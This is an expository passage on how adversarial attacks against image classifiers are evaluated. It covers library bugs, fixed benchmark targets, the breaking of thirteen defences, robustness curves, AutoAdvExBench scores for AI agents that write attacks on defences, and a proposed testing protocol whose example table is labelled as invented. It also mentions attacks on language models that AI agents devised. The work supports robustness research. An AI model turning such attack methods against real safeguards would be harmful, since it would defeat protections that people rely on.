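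On ImageNet, the original code gave a much less effective attack than AdvLib's version unless the user changed the loss. It defaulted to the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib defaulted to the difference of logits ratio.

FGSM gave similar results in five libraries under an L-infinity limit, with an optimality of about 63%. The attack has only one step, so programmers have few choices when they implement it.

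Some of the differences were plain errors. One library's version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and Foolbox's version of another attack could fail when moving an image back into the allowed region. Many libraries also return the last image an attack produced, even if an earlier one was better.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise these results in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and warn users to check an implementation before relying on it. Their main example is the fall from 90.9% to 26% in ART, but they don't mention that this figure is for L1. The fall was 20 points under L-infinity, the distance used in the MIT challenges and most of RobustBench.

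Comparing libraries by their average success rates can also mislead. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports mean success rates of 48.5% for ART, 43.8% for Foolbox and 40.6% for the researchers' own code, and concludes that ART's implementations are more effective. But judging by the numbers of runs, ART ran six kinds of attack, Foolbox five and the custom code four, and only ART ran AutoAttack, the strongest of them. Without AutoAttack, ART's average would be about 45.3%, and its lead over Foolbox would shrink from 4.7 points to 1.5.

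Even "AutoAttack" can refer to different tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and left out one of the four attacks, Fast Adaptive Boundary. These shortcuts are reasonable for comparing models within the paper, since every model was tested the same way, but the resulting accuracies can't be compared with those on RobustBench. The CleverHans developers had asked users to prevent this kind of confusion by reporting the library's version, the attack and every setting they used.

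## Are fixed public models still a sound test of a new attack?

Fixed public models are still a good first test. A new attack that does worse than well-run PGD on the MIT networks is probably weak or has a bug. But a record score on them is now poor evidence that an attack is better than other attacks, and even poorer evidence that it would work on defences not based on adversarial training.

### What a fixed target is good for

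The weights, test images and scoring script are public, so anyone who doubts a result can rerun the attack or score the published file. Anyone can also detect a change to the network by checking its file against the digest from 2017. Years of entries show what accuracy to expect. An attack that leaves the MNIST network with 92% accuracy after 50 restarts has done worse than the organisers' own PGD. One that leaves 60% has found nearly 3,000 adversarial examples that every other attack missed, so the first thing to check is whether it stayed within the perturbation limit.

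Published scores also help researchers judge their own shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a cut-down AutoAttack that gave accuracies about 0.5% higher than the full version. Readers know this only because RobustBench had already published full results for the same models.

Newer targets lack many of these advantages. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. A harmful answer has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a near-perfect score and still let through every harmful answer the judge misses. Companies also update their models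 without announcing it, which can make a result impossible to reproduce.

Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers who want scientific understanding should work on narrow, well-defined problems, as they once could with the pixel limit. They also present the counterargument that the pixel limit was always a toy problem and the field has moved on to real ones. That argument is a good reason not to treat the MIT scores as a measure of security. It matters less for testing an attack, because the test is whether the attack can find the adversarial examples that exist.

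Adversarial training is also still the leading defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how adaptive attacks broke one defence after another over a decade, and names adversarial training as one that still holds up, though it scales poorly to large models.

### Where a fixed target fails

The MNIST leaderboard is saturated. Between August 2018 and August 2021, the record improved by only 79 images. If most of the remaining images have no adversarial example within the limit, a perfect attack would score about the same as a good one.

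Undefended networks have the opposite problem, because every decent attack breaks them completely. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) tests a new query attack on one undefended CIFAR-10 network. Both the new attack and Square Attack fooled it on all 9,498 images it had classified correctly. They differed only in the number of queries, with the new attack averaging 107 and Square Attack 147. The gain in efficiency is real, but a test on one undefended network can't show whether it would hold against a defence.

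Researchers can also tune an attack on the same network and images used to score it. Suppose an attack's score varies by about five images from run to run because of its random starting points. If someone tries 100 equally good settings, the best will look about 12 images better than the average, which is more than the four-image gap between the top two entries on the MNIST board.

The networks are small, and their code was written for the 2017 version of TensorFlow. Old research code often stops working. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) identified 211 defence papers with public code, but the vast majority of the implementations still didn't run after a few hours of work, mostly because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. People can rerun the MIT test only while someone maintains a working copy of the code.

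Several recent papers keep the challenges' rules but use other networks. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests a defence at the same limits on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *SDM* (2026), which introduces a white-box attack, trains new networks with the MIT group's training method and three later methods.

All four of those methods train on PGD examples with the same limit, so they are effectively one kind of defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that dozens of variants of adversarial training differ in ways that matter for training but not for an attacker, and that an attack on one would very likely work on the others. They therefore included only one or a few in their own collection.

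A defence of another kind can defeat an attack in ways that don't arise on the MIT networks. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying a network's class scores by a random factor before returning them. A positive factor never changes which class comes first, but it disrupts attacks that compare scores. Suppose a new square reduces the correct class's lead from 2.0 to 1.9. If the factor is 1.0 for the first query and 1.3 for the second, the attacker sees the lead rise to 2.47 and discards a useful change.

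### Thirteen broken defences

An attack may have to be redesigned for each defence, and a fixed target can't test how well it adapts. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry (2020) studied thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke them all, using only techniques that were already well known. Nearly all the defences' creators had tried adaptive attacks of their own, a practice almost unknown in 2017. But Tramèr and colleagues found that these creators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

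One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 and keeps only the largest, so it passes on (0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output by 0.02, the layer passes on (0, 0.51, 0) instead. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this jump, because the second output is set to zero there.

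The defence's creators reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They tested with transfer attacks and with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts, but not with query attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss jumped up and down and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the network's scores near a clean image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. A flat stretch gives an attack no direction to follow, but comparing points farther apart does, so they estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations for each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, which meant the defence had made adversarial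 training less effective.

That attack uses about two million perturbed copies of each image. On the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, where ordinary gradients already work well, it would probably look like a slower version of PGD with no added benefit. It would rank poorly on a leaderboard for that network, even though it broke a defence that PGD hadn't.

Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking how its class scores changed. PGD examples stood out because the network was unusually confident about them. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of a clean image from another class. The defence's reported detection rate of 71.4% fell to at most 17%, and to zero when they also made the altered images resistant to noise. The MIT scoring script would not have measured this improvement,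 since it checks only whether the label is wrong.

### How rankings change with the limit and the budget

The ranking of two networks can change with the perturbation limit, because images lie at different distances from each network's decision boundary. Suppose the smallest changes that fool network A on five images are 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, and those that fool network B are 0.01, 0.02, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12. At a limit of 0.03, A has 100% accuracy and B has 60%. At 0.08, A's accuracy falls to 0%, while B's is still 60%.

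In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found such a reversal between two real defences. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8 out of 255, an iterated version of FGSM left a TRADES network with 56.8% accuracy and a network trained by the MIT group's method with 48.3%. The median change needed to fool TRADES was also larger, at 0.037 compared with 0.030 on a scale of 0 to 1. But the full robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the limit, shows TRADES ahead at 0.05 and behind at 0.15.

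To draw this curve, the researchers searched for the smallest limit at which an attack succeeded on each image. The benchmark's other curve, for steps or queries, distinguishes a defence that fails after 10 steps from one that lasts for 100, even if both end at zero. It can also show that an attack using a surrogate leads after 100 queries but a slower random search overtakes it later. The group's follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), again presents the curves as the fairer measure.

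The choice of defence can matter even more than the limit. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies from the 2020 benchmark at a limit of 8 out of 255. The last three columns are score-based attacks with up to 20,000 queries:

| Defence | Iterated FGSM, white-box | NATTACK | SPSA | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT group's adversarial training | 48.3% | 48.6% | 61.1% | 65.5% |
| TRADES | 56.8% | 55.8% | 64.9% | 66.7% |
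| Random noise inside the network | 23.5% | 48.6% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 3.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

NATTACK looks as good as a white-box attack on the two adversarially trained networks but is 25 points worse on the network with random noise. Someone who had tested it only on adversarially trained networks would have concluded that access to the weights hardly helps an attack.

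The benchmark used the same attack settings for every defence and left tuning to later work, so some of these gaps might shrink. An untuned attack overestimates robustness at every limit on a curve. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids this by tuning the attack separately for each of four adversarially trained classifiers.

### Setting AI agents to break defences

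Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Five years later, Tramèr and Carlini helped build AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can write such attacks. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course by Google. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images and has to write an attack that stays within the perturbation limit, again 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for the other datasets. There is no limit on computing. A defence counts as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

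The newest published scores are in the final conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from a version four months older.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

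Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. A perfect score may be impossible, though, because some defences may be robust. The MIT group's CIFAR-10 network would narrowly count as unbroken under this rule, because the best attack left it with 43.99% accuracy and half its clean accuracy is about 43.7%.

The March 2025 version also records where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences to classify images in the required format, obtained usable gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. It therefore failed on most of the defences before running an attack. The scores also partly measured skill with old software. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

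Agents can also invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any new defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated search. *MLS-Bench* (2026) asks AI systems to design attacks on image classifiers. It tests the query attacks on five combinations of network and dataset, and its baselines include Square Attack.

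Automated search makes a single fixed target a less trustworthy test. If an agent can try thousands of variants of an attack on one public network, some will do well by exploiting that network's quirks. Testing the final version on networks the agent hasn't seen would reveal this.

### A protocol for testing a new attack

Suppose a researcher has a new white-box attack and wants to know whether it is better than PGD. A sound test would follow these steps:

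1. State what the attack can see. *Random Logit Scaling* is a good example, since it specifies that attackers see the scaled scores, may adapt their queries and can make up to 10,000 of them.
2. Fix the perturbation limit and the budget before looking at results. The budget should include every gradient and prediction, even those spent on failed restarts. If possible, use several limits and budgets and plot curves.
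3. Tune the baselines as carefully as the new attack. If the new attack gets 40 trial settings, PGD should get 40 too, and the images used for tuning should be separate from those used for the final score.
4. Include several kinds of defence, such as an adversarially trained network, a randomised one and one that masks gradients, and adapt every attack to each of them.
5. Record the result for each image, and report how many images the attacks break together as well as separately.
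6. Publish the altered images with the code, preferably as ordinary image files. Others can then check the score without rerunning the attack.

Randomised defences need extra care in the fifth step. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one error. Evaluators should therefore run each final image many times and compare its error rate with that of the unaltered image.

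The AutoAdvExBench website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is a partial example of the last step. It lists each agent's result on each defence, with a log of what the agent did.

These invented results show why the steps matter. Each attack gets the same budget and 1,000 images, and the numbers are images broken:

| Defence | New attack | PGD, default settings | PGD, tuned | New attack and tuned PGD together |
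|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 540 | 525 | 548 | 560 |
| Random noise | 610 | 580 | 640 | 645 |
| Masked gradients | 900 | 350 | 380 | 905 |

If the researcher skips the third step and compares the new attack with default PGD, the new attack does better on every defence. Tuned PGD does better than the new attack on the first two. A researcher who compared the new attack with tuned PGD on only those two would conclude that the new attack is worse and might abandon it, although it breaks 520 more images than tuned PGD on the third defence.

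The per-image results show that, on the adversarially trained network, the new attack breaks 12 images that tuned PGD misses, although it breaks eight fewer overall. It would therefore be worth adding to a set of attacks even if nobody tested it on masked gradients.
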